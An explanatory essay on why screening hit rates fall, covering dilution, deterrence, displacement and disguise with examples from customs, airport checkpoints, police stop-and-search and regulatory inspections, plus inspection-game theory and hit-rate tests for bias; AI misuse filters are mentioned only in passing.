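# Why the hit rate of screening falls when people adapt to it, and what that means for AI misuse filters

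## What is a screening hit rate, and what can make it fall?

Screening means checking many cases to find the few that break a rule. Customs officers open suitcases, police stop cars, employers test urine for drugs, and email providers filter out spam. Companies that run AI systems pass users' requests through misuse filters, which are models or rules that check for prohibited use. Most screeners measure their results by the hit rate, also called the yield or find rate, which is the share of checks that find something.

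People use the hit rate to judge whether screening works, but a fall in it is hard to interpret. Fewer people may be breaking the rule, or just as many may be breaking it but have learned how to get past the officers.

### The terms, and one equation

In a hypothetical customs hall, 200 of 10,000 travellers carry contraband. The *base rate*, the share of all cases that are violations, is 2%. The officers can check 1,000 people, so the *screening intensity*, the share of all cases that they check, is 10%. They choose whom to check by a rule (certain flights, say, or certain kinds of luggage), and 6% of the people they choose are carriers, three times the base rate. The officers therefore check 60 carriers, and they find the contraband on 48 of them. Their *detection probability*, the chance that a check finds a violation that is present, is 0.8. The *miss rate*, the chance that a check fails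 to find it, is 0.2.

With 48 hits in 1,000 checks the hit rate is 4.8%. The general relation is

hit rate = share of violators among those checked × detection probability

or here 0.06 × 0.8 = 0.048. This is an identity, true by definition whatever the travellers do, so anything that moves the hit rate has to move one of the two terms on the right. What the equation leaves out matters just as much. In this hall 152 carriers get through, 12 because an officer missed the contraband and 140 because nobody checked them. The officers' own records contain only the 1,000 checks and the 48 hits. They do not contain the 200, the 60 or the 0.8.

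A check can also flag someone who carries nothing, as when a sniffer dog sits down beside a clean bag. The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent cases that a check flags. In the example, 940 of the 1,000 people carry nothing, so at a false positive rate of 5% the officers would flag 47 of them, almost as many as the 48 real finds. These false flags don't affect the hit rate if someone opens every flagged bag and counts only the real finds. If nobody does, and every flag counts as a hit, the measured rate is 9.5% and is less sensitive to real change. Halving the number of carriers would lower it by only about a quarter.

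Psychologists use "hit rate" differently, to mean the detection probability, which in the customs hall is 80% rather than 4.8%. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* uses the term this way when it reports that hit rates fall as threats in baggage become rarer, meaning that screeners miss a larger share of the threats present.

A hit rate also depends on what counts as a hit. Between August and November 1998, police in Indianapolis ran six roadblocks to look for illegal drugs, stopped 1,161 vehicles and arrested 104 motorists. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000) gives the programme's hit rate as about 9%. Only 55 of those arrests were for drug crimes, and counting only those gives a hit rate of 4.7%.

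A hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of screenings, so it can fall even when the number of hits barely changes. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints at U.S. airports, found 6,737 firearms in 2023 and 6,678 in 2024, a drop of less than 1%. But passenger numbers grew from 858 million to 904 million, and TSA (2025) reports that the rate fell from 7.8 to 7.4 firearms per million people. The rate can also fall while the number of hits rises. TSA (2024) reported finding 3,269 firearms in the first half of 2024, 18 more than a year earlier, but the number of passengers rose by nearly 7%, so the rate fell by about 6%.

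Every airline passenger goes through a checkpoint, so the share of carriers among those checked is the base rate. The identity then leaves two explanations for the fall. Either a smaller share of passengers brought guns, or officers missed a larger share of the guns, and the hit rate alone can't show which. An opinion piece in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked whether travellers should celebrate the drop or worry about it, and suggested one reassuring cause, that Americans may have bought fewer guns in 2024 than in any of the previous four years.

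### Five causes

A hit rate can fall even if the people being screened don't change their behaviour. One cause is *dilution*, where extra checks reach people who are less likely to be carriers. Suppose the officers in the customs hall triple their checks to 3,000. They were already checking the travellers who looked most suspicious under their rule, so the extra 2,000 checks reach more ordinary people and include perhaps 30 more carriers. With 90 carriers in 3,000 checks, and detection still at 0.8, the officers make 72 hits. The hit rate halves to 2.4%, although they catch 50% more people than before.

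The hit rate can also fall because people respond to the screening. An *adaptive adversary* is someone who changes their behaviour in response to the check. The term covers a commuter who buys a ticket only because inspectors are around, as well as a trafficker or a spy. Such people can respond in three ways. The first is *deterrence*, where they stop the violation because of the checks, as the screener wants. The second is *displacement*, where they move to a place, time or channel that nobody checks. The third is *disguise*, where they still go through the check but make the violation harder to detect.

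The U.S. Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Lexicon* (2010) calls a risk adaptive when it comes from people who can change their behaviour or characteristics in reaction to protective measures. It uses "threat shifting" for their attempts to avoid or overcome an obstacle, which include waiting, picking a less protected target, putting in more resources, and changing their weapon or route. *Threat Shifting*, a glossary entry from the U.S. standards institute NIST, gives nearly the same definition for computer security. The term covers both displacement (waiting or going elsewhere) and disguise (using a new method that the check handles badly), and an adversary can do both. According to the record before the Supreme Court in *National Treasury Employees Union v. Von Raab* (1989), drug traffickers chose their source locations and routes with care and also hid their goods in ever more elaborate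 ways.

The remaining cause is that the screener gets worse. Psychologists have closely studied one version of this, the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare ("prevalence" means the base rate). *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on the effect, in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the researchers cut the share of cases with a target from 50% to 1%.

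*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) attributes such changes mainly to searchers' threshold for saying that a target is present, and much less to a reduced ability to tell targets from clutter. Someone who has looked at hundreds of clean bags demands more evidence before calling the next one suspicious, so misses go up while false positives usually go down. Searchers also look at fewer objects in each image. Feedback seems to strengthen the tendency to demand more evidence, since a person who learns after every bag that it was clean comes to expect clean bags. Without feedback, this tendency weakens or disappears, and in some sorting tasks people instead start to count borderline cases as targets.

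Expertise gives little protection against the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists and TSA officers. The radiologists are a useful case because tumours don't adapt to avoid detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* puts the incidence of breast cancer in Australia at about 115 per 100,000, and rarity alone can be enough to make radiologists miss a larger share of cancers.

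Successful deterrence at a checkpoint could therefore make the officers worse at detecting contraband, because it becomes rarer. If the share of carriers halves from 6% to 3% and detection slips from 0.8 to 0.7 as a result, the hit rate falls to 2.1%, and the officers miss a few carriers they would once have caught. It is hard to say how much this matters in practice, because the experiments that Caruso and colleagues collected compare a target share of around half with one of 30% or less, whereas the share at this checkpoint was only 6% to begin with.

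### One hit rate, three outcomes

Let the hit rate in the customs hall halve from 4.8% to 2.4%, with the officers still checking 1,000 people by the same rule.

| What changes | Carriers in all | Carriers checked | Detection probability | Hits | Hit rate | Carriers who get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 60 | 0.8 | 48 | 4.8% | 152 |
| Half the carriers stop (deterrence) | 100 | 30 | 0.8 | 24 | 2.4% | 76 |
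| Half the carriers go round the checkpoint (displacement) | 200 | 30 | 0.8 | 24 | 2.4% | 176 |
| Detection falls by half (disguise, or a worse screener) | 200 | 60 | 0.4 | 24 | 2.4% | 176 |

If half the carriers give up, half as much contraband gets past customs. If that half go around customs instead, or if the officers' detection rate falls to 0.4, more gets past than before the hit rate fell. The officers record 24 hits in 1,000 checks in all three cases, so only evidence other than the hit rate can distinguish the success from the two failures.

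Real falls in the hit rate combine deterrence and evasion. Suppose 100 carriers stop coming through the checkpoint, some because they have quit and the rest because they have found a way round it. The officers lose 24 hits. If exactly 24 of the 100 have quit, 152 carriers still get through, the same number as at the start. The country is better off than before if more than 24 have quit, and worse off if fewer have. So the checks can do some good even when deterrence doesn't account for most of the fall. The mix of travellers in a customs hall also changes from season to season for reasons unrelated to customs, which is a form of drift.

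The 176 in the displacement row may overstate the damage, because it leaves out any burden that shifting puts on adversaries. DHS notes that police who occupy one street corner may only send the drug dealers a few blocks away, and that such shifts are often, but not always, effortless. Adversaries may lose time, spend more, expose themselves to other checks, or settle for a less important target. They may also end up with a plan that is more likely to succeed or does more harm, in which case 176 understates the damage.

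### Why a low hit rate is not in itself a fault

In *National Treasury Employees Union v. Von Raab*, the Supreme Court considered a drug-testing programme with a very low hit rate. The U.S. Customs Service required employees to take a drug test if they wanted promotion to jobs that involved stopping drugs or carrying a gun. No more than 5 of 3,600 employees tested positive, or about 0.14%. The union argued that the programme was unjustified because it found so few drug users, and that users could beat the test by abstaining temporarily or tampering with the sample.

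The majority rejected both arguments. It said evasion was risky because the time a drug takes to leave the body varies from person to person and can be as long as 22 days, and because the people who collected the samples took precautions against tampering. It compared the few positives to the results of airport screening, which had covered more than 9.5 billion people over 15 years and found 42,000 firearms, or 4.4 per million. It held that when the aim is to deter dangerous conduct, a low incidence of that conduct is better seen as "a hallmark of success".

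That is true but incomplete. Perfect deterrence would bring the hit rate to zero, and abolishing the checks as useless would then be a mistake. In a related warning about crime and terrorism, DHS says that an estimate of the risk without countermeasures is a poor one if it leaves out how adversaries would respond to their absence. The 2024 rate of 7.4 guns per million passengers is not a forecast of what people would carry onto aircraft if the checkpoints closed.

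But a low rate does not prove deterrence either. Justice Scalia, in dissent, quoted the Commissioner of Customs, who believed that his service was "largely drug-free" and said that drug use by employees was not the reason for the programme. If he was right, few employees used drugs even before testing began, and there was little to deter. Five positives in 3,600 tests are compatible with the majority's view, with Scalia's and with the union's suspicion that users were beating the test. What counts as deterrence also depends on the programme's aim. A drug user who decides not to apply for promotion has been deterred if the aim is to keep drug users out of sensitive posts, but only displaced if the aim is to have no drug use anywhere in the service.

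A high hit rate does not justify a programme either. The hit rate at the Indianapolis roadblocks was more than sixty times that of the Customs drug tests, but the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the roadblocks because their main purpose was ordinary crime control.

Indiana's courts have been less willing to assume that checkpoints deter drunk driving. The Indiana Court of Appeals (2012) describes an earlier sobriety checkpoint where police stopped 70 drivers and arrested two for drunk driving. The state's supreme court refused to infer from the low arrest rate that the checkpoint had kept drunk drivers off the road, because there was no evidence that anyone had announced it in advance.

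## Does the hit rate fall simply because more people are checked?

Checking more people can lower the hit rate by itself. In the customs hall, the officers check 1,000 of the 10,000 travellers and find contraband on 48, a hit rate of 4.8%. Suppose they double their checks and, having no other suspicions to go on, choose the second 1,000 at random from the remaining 9,000 travellers. Of those 9,000, 140 carry contraband, so the second group contains about 16 carriers, and the officers find about 12 of them. The *marginal hit rate*, the rate for the added checks alone, is 1.2%. The overall rate for all 2,000 checks is 3.0%, down from 4.8%.

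Customs seizes a quarter more contraband, but the average falls because it now mixes good checks with poorer ones.

How far the hit rate falls depends on how well the officers targeted the first 1,000 people. If they had chosen those at random too, they would have made 16 hits in each 1,000, and the hit rate would have stayed at 1.6% however many people they checked.

Someone who sees only the totals can still work out the marginal rate:

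marginal hit rate = added hits ÷ added checks

The formula assumes that the original checks would have kept yielding what they did before. The customs hall example is set up so that this is true. In real records, the two totals are usually a year or more apart, so the assumption may well be wrong.

### Stop and search in England and Wales

Police in England and Wales can search a person or vehicle without a warrant if they have reasonable grounds to suspect they will find drugs, weapons or stolen goods. Their main power to do so is section 1 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. Searches under it fell from 2010/11 to 2017/18. They then rose, partly because forces wanted to act against knife crime. The Home Office's *Police powers and procedures, England and Wales, year ending 31 March 2019* (2019) puts the rise in 2018/19 at 32%, from 279,728 searches to 370,454. Arrests from these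 searches rose by only 21%, from 48,106 to 58,251.

The arrest rate therefore fell only slightly, from 17.2% to 15.7%. But there were 90,726 more searches and only 10,145 more arrests. If nothing else changed, the added searches led to arrests 11.2% of the time, about two-thirds of the old rate.

Searches increased more the next year, and the added searches led to an arrest less often. According to ITV News' *Metropolitan Police have highest rate of stop and search in the country* (2020), searches rose by 53% to 558,973 and arrests by 28% to 73,423. On the same assumption, 8.2% of the added searches led to an arrest, about half the previous year's average.

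The earlier decline in searches fits too. Between 2010/11 and 2013/14 the police cut the annual number of searches by about 300,000, yet arrests stayed fairly stable, which the Home Office takes as a sign of better targeting. Police can target searches by the strength of their grounds. The police inspectorate for England and Wales has reported that searches on strong or moderate grounds find something 31% of the time, and searches on weak grounds 16%. A force that carries on searching after it runs out of strong or moderate grounds can expect the additional searches to find something about half as often.

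The assumption that nothing else changed is a strong one. Searches for offensive weapons grew by 54% in 2018/19, much faster than other searches. Weapons arrests per hundred weapons searches fell from about 17 in the first year to 14 in the second, while the equivalent rate for drugs fell only from about 13 to 12. The rate therefore fell most where searches had grown most, as we would expect from dilution, but we would also see this if some young men had started leaving their knives at home. The estimate is also sensitive to the yield of the old searches. If that had slipped from 17.2% to 16% for any reason, the added searches would have yielded nearly 15%, and there would have been little dilution.

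Arrests are also a narrow measure of success. Across all search powers in 2018/19, 27% of searches led to further action, but only 15% led to an arrest.

### Operation BLUNT 2

An earlier surge of searches in London provides better evidence of whether people had stopped carrying knives, because ambulance records can be compared with the arrests. In May 2008 the Metropolitan Police began Operation BLUNT 2 against knife crime. Most of the extra searches used a different power, section 60 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, which lets officers search people without reasonable suspicion when they anticipate violence.

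The Home Office evaluation *Do initiatives involving substantial increases in stop and search reduce crime?* (McCandless, Feist and colleagues, 2016) gives the force's section 60 searches and arrests by year. The rates here are each year's arrests divided by that year's searches.

| Year | Section 60 searches | Arrests | Arrest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007/08 | 17,653 | 633 | 3.6% |
| 2008/09 | 114,316 | 2,757 | 2.4% |
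| 2009/10 | 90,869 | 1,993 | 2.2% |
| 2010/11 | 53,509 | 1,084 | 2.0% |
| 2011/12 | 39,352 | 1,017 | 2.6% |
| 2012/13 | 3,162 | 178 | 5.6% |

The arrest rate fell by about a third in the first year. The halving reported in the evaluation, from 4% to 2%, is partly due to rounding. The added searches led to arrests 2.2% of the time, roughly three-fifths of the old rate. So even under a power that requires no suspicion of the individual, police made more arrests per search when they made fewer searches.

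Dilution is a weaker explanation for what happened as the number of searches fell. By 2010/11 the force had cut these searches by more than half from their peak. If dilution were the cause, the arrest rate should have risen, but it kept falling. It recovered properly only once the police had almost stopped using the power. The rate may have kept falling because fewer people were carrying weapons or because officers dropped productive searches along with unproductive ones, but we can't tell which from the table.

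The police had sorted the 32 London boroughs into three tiers. In the ten that got the most resources, weapons searches under all powers rose from 34,154 to 123,335 in a year. In the sixteen that got the least, they rose from 21,989 to 40,092. Over roughly the same period, knife robberies in the top ten fell by 10% and knife assaults by 19%, so the operation seems to have worked if we look only at those boroughs.

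But crime was falling elsewhere too. McCandless and colleagues used a difference-in-difference analysis, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the treated group. Their main analysis compared the top two tiers, grouped together, with the sixteen least-resourced boroughs. After allowing for population, unemployment and other differences between boroughs, they found no statistically significant reduction in any of the crimes they examined. Ambulance call-outs for knife injuries, which don't depend on victims' reports or police records, fell less in the heavily searched boroughs and were about 16% higher than the trend in the comparison boroughs would have predicted.

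This counts against deterrence as the reason for the low arrest rate. If the surge had led people to leave their knives at home, knife injuries should have fallen faster where the surge was largest. In the top ten boroughs, weapons searches more than tripled while recorded possession offences fell by 5%, which also suggests that the extra searches found little.

The evaluation could have missed a fall in crime on a few streets for a few days, because it analysed whole London boroughs, which average more than 200,000 people. Weapons searches also rose by 82% in the comparison boroughs, so the study compares a huge increase with a moderate one and does not measure the effect of having no searches. McCandless and colleagues describe a 1970s experiment in San Diego in which police suspended street questioning in one area, and the kinds of crime that questioning might suppress went up there. The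 first checks may deter people while later ones add nothing, in which case deterrence has diminishing returns, as hits do.

### When police frisk fewer people

If adding checks lowers the hit rate, removing them should raise it. *Stop and Frisk Around the Country* (Abrams and Goonetilleke, 2025) uses records of more than 8 million pedestrian and vehicle stops in 16 U.S. cities between 2019 and 2023, when police cut back sharply on frisks. A frisk is a pat-down for weapons, which an officer may do only on reasonable suspicion that the person is armed and dangerous.

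As the number of frisks fell, the share that turned up a gun rose in almost all the cities, but the share that turned up contraband of any kind, which is mostly drugs, hardly changed.

Abrams and Goonetilleke set out two models of how officers might choose whom to frisk. In the first, officers frisk the most suspicious people first, so total finds climb steeply and then flatten out as fewer likely carriers remain. In the second, officers have no useful information about who is carrying, or no reason to use it, so total finds rise in a straight line with the number of frisks and the hit rate stays the same. Gun finds look like the first model and drug finds like the second. Abrams and Goonetilleke think this is because the law requires officers to select for weapons, which makes any drugs they find incidental. If they are right, the same set of frisks can show dilution when a hit means finding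 a gun but not when it means finding drugs.

They caution that none of this is causal. The period includes the pandemic and the protests after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, and people other than police may also have changed their behaviour. If more people carried guns in 2023 than in 2019, the gun hit rate would have risen even if officers were no better at choosing whom to frisk. Some equilibrium models of police search predict that more people will carry guns when police frisk fewer people. The hit rates were low in any case, at no more than 10% of frisks in any city and only 2% in San Diego in 2023.

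### Texas troopers, who show no dilution

The best evidence on the other side comes from highway patrol troopers in Texas. In *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, Feigenberg and Miller (2021) studied searches of drivers stopped for speeding. Troopers search about 1% of these drivers overall, but a trooper at the 10th percentile searches almost nobody, and one at the 90th percentile searches 3%.

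Troopers who search twice as often find contraband twice as often, so the hit rate per search stays about the same. If every trooper started with the most suspicious drivers, those who search more would also have to search less suspicious ones, and their hit rates would be lower.

The comparison is fair only if the troopers meet similar drivers. On a given stretch of road at a given time of the week, which trooper stops a speeding car depends largely on shift schedules and where each patrol car happens to be, so the authors treat it as random. They also compared the outcomes when the same motorist was stopped more than once, and the outcomes on either side of the borders between patrol areas, where the highway is the same but the troopers change. Both comparisons supported the original result.

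Dilution could still be hidden in these figures if the troopers who search most are also the best at spotting carriers. Their skill would keep their hit rates up, even though each of them would find less per search if they searched more. Feigenberg and Miller therefore also compared the same trooper's finds across places where other troopers searched more or less. They could not statistically distinguish the result from that of the comparison between troopers.

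Their explanation is that troopers can pick out a group of drivers worth searching but can't tell which of them are more likely to be carrying contraband. The hit rate is therefore the same whether troopers search a third of that group or all of it.

The customs hall example can be changed to work this way. Suppose the officers' rule picks out 3,000 travellers, of whom 180 are carriers, and the officers cannot rank the people within that group. The hit rate is then 4.8% whether they check 1,000, 2,000 or all 3,000. The remaining 7,000 travellers include only 20 carriers, so the next 1,000 checks produce about two hits, a marginal rate of 0.2%. An official who saw the hit rate hold steady through the first two expansions would have had no warning of this drop. The Texas data cover troopers who search a few per cent of the drivers they stop, and it would be rash to assume that the hit rate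 would hold if they searched 30%.

Feigenberg and Miller also cite the 2014 surge of troopers to the Texas border. The operation was well publicised and searches rose dramatically, but the hit rate changed little. They read this as a sign that the extra searches deterred few people from carrying contraband. The result counts against dilution too, since dilution and deterrence both lower the hit rate. They mention a New York policy that increased searches and frisks in particular places without affecting hit rates.

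Other traffic data are mixed. Abrams and Goonetilleke describe work by Gelbach (2021), who found that Florida officers who searched more had lower hit rates, as dilution predicts. In Harris County, Texas, officers who searched more had higher hit rates among white and Hispanic drivers.

The difference between average and marginal hit rates also matters for fairness. Texas troopers searched black drivers about 160% more often, and Hispanic drivers about 70% more often, than white drivers stopped at similar places and times. These searches were about 15% and 30% less likely, respectively, to find anything than searches of white drivers. If the hit rate doesn't fall as searches increase, the average and marginal rates are the same, so the last black and Hispanic drivers searched were also less likely to be carrying contraband. Otherwise, a defender of the practice could argue that the marginal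 rates might not be lower, and that searching fewer black and Hispanic drivers might mean giving up good searches. Economists call this the inframarginality problem. Feigenberg and Miller conclude that troopers could search all groups at the same rate, make as many searches overall, and find more contraband.

### Random inspections in Gujarat

It is debatable which searches in police records were the added ones, but the added checks are clear in an experiment described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). The researchers worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the rate of inspection at a treatment group of industrial plants. The regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random instead of sending inspectors where it expected trouble.

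The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose itself, and the plants that received random inspections improved their compliance only slightly. The authors suspect that the effect on compliance was weak because the random inspections were poorly targeted.

When the regulator is free to choose which plants to inspect, it concentrates heavily on a few. Half of all plants get fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expects to be dirtiest may get ten. Duflo and colleagues modelled the regulator's decisions and used the experiment to estimate the model's key quantities. In their simulations, inspections assigned by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random, even though they judge that the regulator has poor information about how much each plant pollutes.

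The three-to-one figure measures reductions in pollution, not violations found, so it isn't a ratio of hit rates. The experiment also tests an extreme kind of expansion, because the extra inspections in Gujarat were chosen without the regulator's judgement, much as the customs officers drew their second 1,000 travellers at random. The Texas troopers who searched more still used the same sort of judgement as those who searched less. If the regulator had chosen the extra inspections in Gujarat too, the drop might have been smaller.

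### When to expect dilution

Adding checks lowers the hit rate only if the screener can tell likely cases from unlikely ones and is already checking most of the likely ones. The Gujarat regulator could pick out dirty plants to some extent, and the experiment sent inspectors to other plants. Texas troopers seem to have had plenty of equally suspicious drivers left to search. Abrams and Goonetilleke expect diminishing returns mainly where officers know the people they are watching, as on a regular foot beat, and least on a highway, where an officer may decide after watching for a few seconds.

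The size of the expansion also matters. London's section 60 searches rose more than sixfold in a year, and no police force is likely to have found six times as many equally good reasons to search people. A 5% rise in searches might have no visible effect on the hit rate.

Dilution is impossible where the screener already checks everyone, so it can't explain the fall in the rate of gun finds at American airports.

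Selection can also improve while the number of checks grows. The Home Office's *Police powers and procedures* (2025) reports 528,582 searches in England and Wales in 2024/25, under all powers, with an arrest rate of 14.9%. In 2019/20, with only slightly more searches, the rate was about 13%. In London, LBC's *Met Police increased use of stop and search by a fifth* reports that searches rose by almost 20% over a year and that 36% of those in July 2026 found evidence of an offence, the highest rate in the force's history. The force credits "more precise and considered stops". That may be right, but July is a single month, and these searches mostly find drugs (more than 27,800 times in 2025, compared with at least 3,800 weapons found). Officers could therefore raise the overall rate by getting better at finding drugs but no better at finding knives.

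## What does theory predict when those screened respond?

If dilution doesn't fully explain the fall in the hit rate and people do respond to checks, the screener usually reacts in turn. Theorists use a model called the *inspection game* to predict how the two sides will end up behaving. In its simplest form, the hit rate settles at a level that depends only on what a check costs the screener and what a hit is worth to him, so, oddly, harsher penalties and better hiding places don't change it.

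### The inspection game

Suppose every traveller in a new customs hall could carry contraband. A carrier who gets through gains *b*, say $100, and one who is caught gains nothing and loses *F*, say $4,900. Officers check each traveller with probability *q*, and checking a carrier finds the contraband with probability *d*, here 0.8. They therefore catch a carrier with probability *qd*.

Carrying pays if the expected gain, (1 − qd)b, is larger than the expected loss, qdF. A traveller is indifferent when the two are equal:

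(1 − qd)b = qdF

Adding qdb to both sides gives b = qd(b + F), and so

q = b / (d(b + F))

With these numbers, q is 100 / (0.8 × 5,000), or 2.5%. Everybody carries if the officers check less than 2.5% of people, and nobody does if they check more.

The officers have a calculation of their own. Each check costs them *c*, say $50, and they value each hit at *v*, say $1,000. An average check brings in the hit rate times v, so checking is worth the trouble only if the hit rate is above c/v. They are indifferent when

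hit rate = c / v

which here is 5%. Since a check finds only 80% of the contraband present, a hit rate of 5% means that 6.25% of travellers are carrying.

Neither side can keep doing the same thing all the time. If everyone carried, the officers would check everyone, so nobody would carry, so the officers would stop checking, and everyone would carry again. The only stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing course alone. There, travellers are indifferent between carrying and not carrying, and officers are indifferent between checking and not checking. Of 10,000 travellers, 625 carry, and the officers check 250 at random and make 12 or 13 hits. The travellers' gains and losses determine how often the officers check, and the officers' costs determine how many travellers carry.

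Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, calls it the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" to treat an opponent who reacts to you like the weather. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as given, because rain doesn't react to umbrellas, but police do react to speeding. When a legislature raises the fine, drivers may well slow down at first. The police then find fewer speeders and patrol less, so drivers speed up again, until speeding is as common as before but there are fewer patrols. In Tsebelis's game, welfare programmes that make an honest life more attractive also reduce policing rather than crime.

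The customs hall shows what happens when one number changes at a time and both sides have had time to adjust.

| Change | Share checked | Hit rate | Share who carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.5% | 5% | 6.25% |
| Penalty rises to $9,900 | 1.25% | 5% | 6.25% |
| Cost of a check halves to $25 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| Detection probability halves to 0.4 | 5% | 5% | 12.5% |

The harsher penalty halves the rate of checking but doesn't change the rate of carrying, as in Tsebelis's game. Cheaper checks halve both the hit rate and the rate of carrying, because officers now find it worthwhile to keep checking at hit rates that would once have made them stop. So a fall in the hit rate can be good news, because it can mean that checks have become cheaper.

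If carriers find hiding places that halve the chance that a check catches them, carrying becomes worthwhile for more people, and the officers respond with more checks. The hit rate returns to 5%, but there are now twice as many carriers. The hit rate can therefore be steady even when people have learned to evade the check.

### Assumptions, and a screener who can commit

The travellers in this game are all alike, know the rate of checking and act on a calculation of gains and losses. The officers care only about hits and can check as many or as few people as they like. Tsebelis argues that the result holds under weaker assumptions. The two sides can be slightly unsure of each other's payoffs, and they needn't calculate, so long as they gradually shift towards whatever has been working better for them.

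The claim about penalties holds less generally, because it assumes that officers check less when hits become rare. Many agencies have a fixed budget or a legal duty to keep checking. Suppose officers always check 5% of travellers, and travellers' gains from carrying are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000. With a penalty of $4,900, carrying pays for anyone who stands to gain more than about $204, which is 80% of travellers. With a penalty of $9,900, the cut-off rises to about $412, and 59% carry. In this case the harsher penalty deters carrying, as legislators hope, and the hit rate falls.

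People may also not know how often checks happen. In a model that economists tested on drink-driving checks in Rajasthan, drivers learn this over time.

The outcome changes most if the screener can commit to a rate in advance and people believe it. If officers commit to checking 2.6% of the 10,000 identical travellers in the first example, they make 260 checks, only ten more than before, and nobody carries. Without the commitment, 625 people carried and more than 600 got through. But all 260 checks now find nothing. By the officers' own accounting each one wastes $50, so they are always tempted to skip checks, and once travellers suspect that they do, carrying resumes. A screener who has to justify each year's budget by last year's hits will find it hard to make such a commitment. Commitment also makes harsh penalties useful again, because with a penalty of $9,900, a promise to check 1.3%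 is enough to deter everyone.

It can even make sense to concentrate checks on a few occasions and announce them beforehand. If the officers can check only 1.3% of travellers and the penalty is still $4,900, spreading the checks evenly deters nobody. If they announce a rate of 2.6% on half the days, chosen at random, and check nobody on the others, they deter everyone on the days they work, provided that travellers can't move their trips to other days. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2003), in *Estimating Deterrence Effects Using Random Crackdowns*, showed that announced crackdowns can be part of the best strategy for police who want to minimise crime. The published version, *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (2010), found support for the theory in traffic data from the Belgian police.

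### Equal hit rates across groups

Real travellers differ, and officers can see some of the differences. Suppose one group gains $100 from carrying and another gains $200. The formula for q gives a checking rate of 2.5% for the first group and about 4.9% for the second. The hit rate is 5% in both, since c/v is the same. If it were 8% in one group and 4% in the other, every officer who wanted hits would switch to checking the first group. Its members would then carry less, while members of the neglected group would carry more.

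Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, built a test for prejudice on this idea. A higher search rate for one race doesn't by itself show prejudice, because police may only be searching where they are more likely to find contraband. They instead treat a lower hit rate as the sign of prejudice. Prejudiced officers behave as if searching the group they dislike took less effort, so they keep searching it after its hit rate has dropped below everyone else's.

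They applied the test to Interstate 95 in Maryland, where black drivers were 18% of motorists in the late 1990s but 63% of those searched. Searches of black drivers found drugs 34% of the time and searches of white drivers 32%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They concluded that the data were consistent with no prejudice against black drivers. Searches of Hispanic drivers found drugs only 11% of the time. If police want to find only large hauls, the same data suggest bias against white drivers.

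The hit rates were equal only on Interstate 95, which accounts for about a third of the searches that the Maryland police recorded and was the subject of a lawsuit over racial profiling. In *Reconsidering Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, Sanga (2009) looked at all the force's recorded searches in the same years and found hit rates of 35% for white drivers, 29% for black drivers and 10% for Hispanic drivers. He suggests that police may have changed their behaviour on the interstate because of the suit.

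Sanga also reports that hit rates on and off the interstate were similar until around 2002, after which the interstate rate fell to a low of 8.7% in 2004. He gives three possible reasons for the low rates there. Police may search too much because of the road's reputation, traffickers may have responded to the searches, or officers may value finds there more, for example because the quantities are larger. The last would be a rise in v, which by the formula would lower the hit rate even if traffickers did nothing unusual.

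### Changing how one looks to the searcher

Drivers can also change the features that officers use to decide whom to search, for example by switching to a different kind of car. *Using Hit Rate Tests to Test for Racial Bias in Law Enforcement* (Persico and Todd, 2004) adds this to the model. Someone from a heavily searched group can, at a cost, pass as a member of another group or pay one of its members to carry the contraband. This lowers the chance of a search, but not the chance that a search finds the contraband.

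The theory still predicts equal hit rates when smugglers adapt, because officers respond to what they see. If smugglers switch from sports cars to family cars, searches of family cars start to find more, and officers search more of them until the two rates are equal again. The theory therefore allows smugglers to change their disguises a great deal while hit rates look stable. The only limits are the cost of a disguise and the fact that it becomes less useful as officers catch on.

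Persico and Todd tested the prediction on 2,288 searches that police in Wichita, Kansas, made in 2001. Police found something in 22% to 23% of searches of both black and white drivers, and in about 19% of searches of Hispanic drivers. The differences were not statistically significant. Persico and Todd also collected results from other U.S. police forces and concluded that black and white drivers usually have fairly similar hit rates, even where their search rates differ widely. The hit rates for Hispanic drivers tend to be lower.

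In Wichita, searches found contraband clearly more often at night (23%) than by day (17%). Persico and Todd suggest that searching may cost more at night because officers may earn more then, which would raise c/v. That is reasonable, but it shows a weakness of the test. If an unmeasured difference in cost can explain unequal hit rates between night and day, it can also explain unequal rates between neighbourhoods, and so between races. In Maryland, Sanga found that the location of searches explained about a fifth of the gap between black and white drivers.

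### Average rates, and offenders who don't respond

A more basic objection is the inframarginality problem. Prejudice should show in the marginal hit rate, but the records give only the average. Knowles and colleagues avoid this problem because, in their model, all drivers that unprejudiced officers search are equally likely to be carrying contraband, so the average and marginal rates are the same.

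Anwar and Fang (2005) point out in *An Alternative Test of Racial Prejudice in Motor Vehicle Searches* that if every driver whom police might search is equally likely to be guilty, then nothing an officer notices at the roadside, such as the driver's manner or things on the back seat, can help him decide whom to search. Yet police guidelines tell officers to rely on such signs. If the signs do carry information, some drivers are much more suspicious than others, and average hit rates can differ between groups even if officers treat the marginal driver of each group alike.

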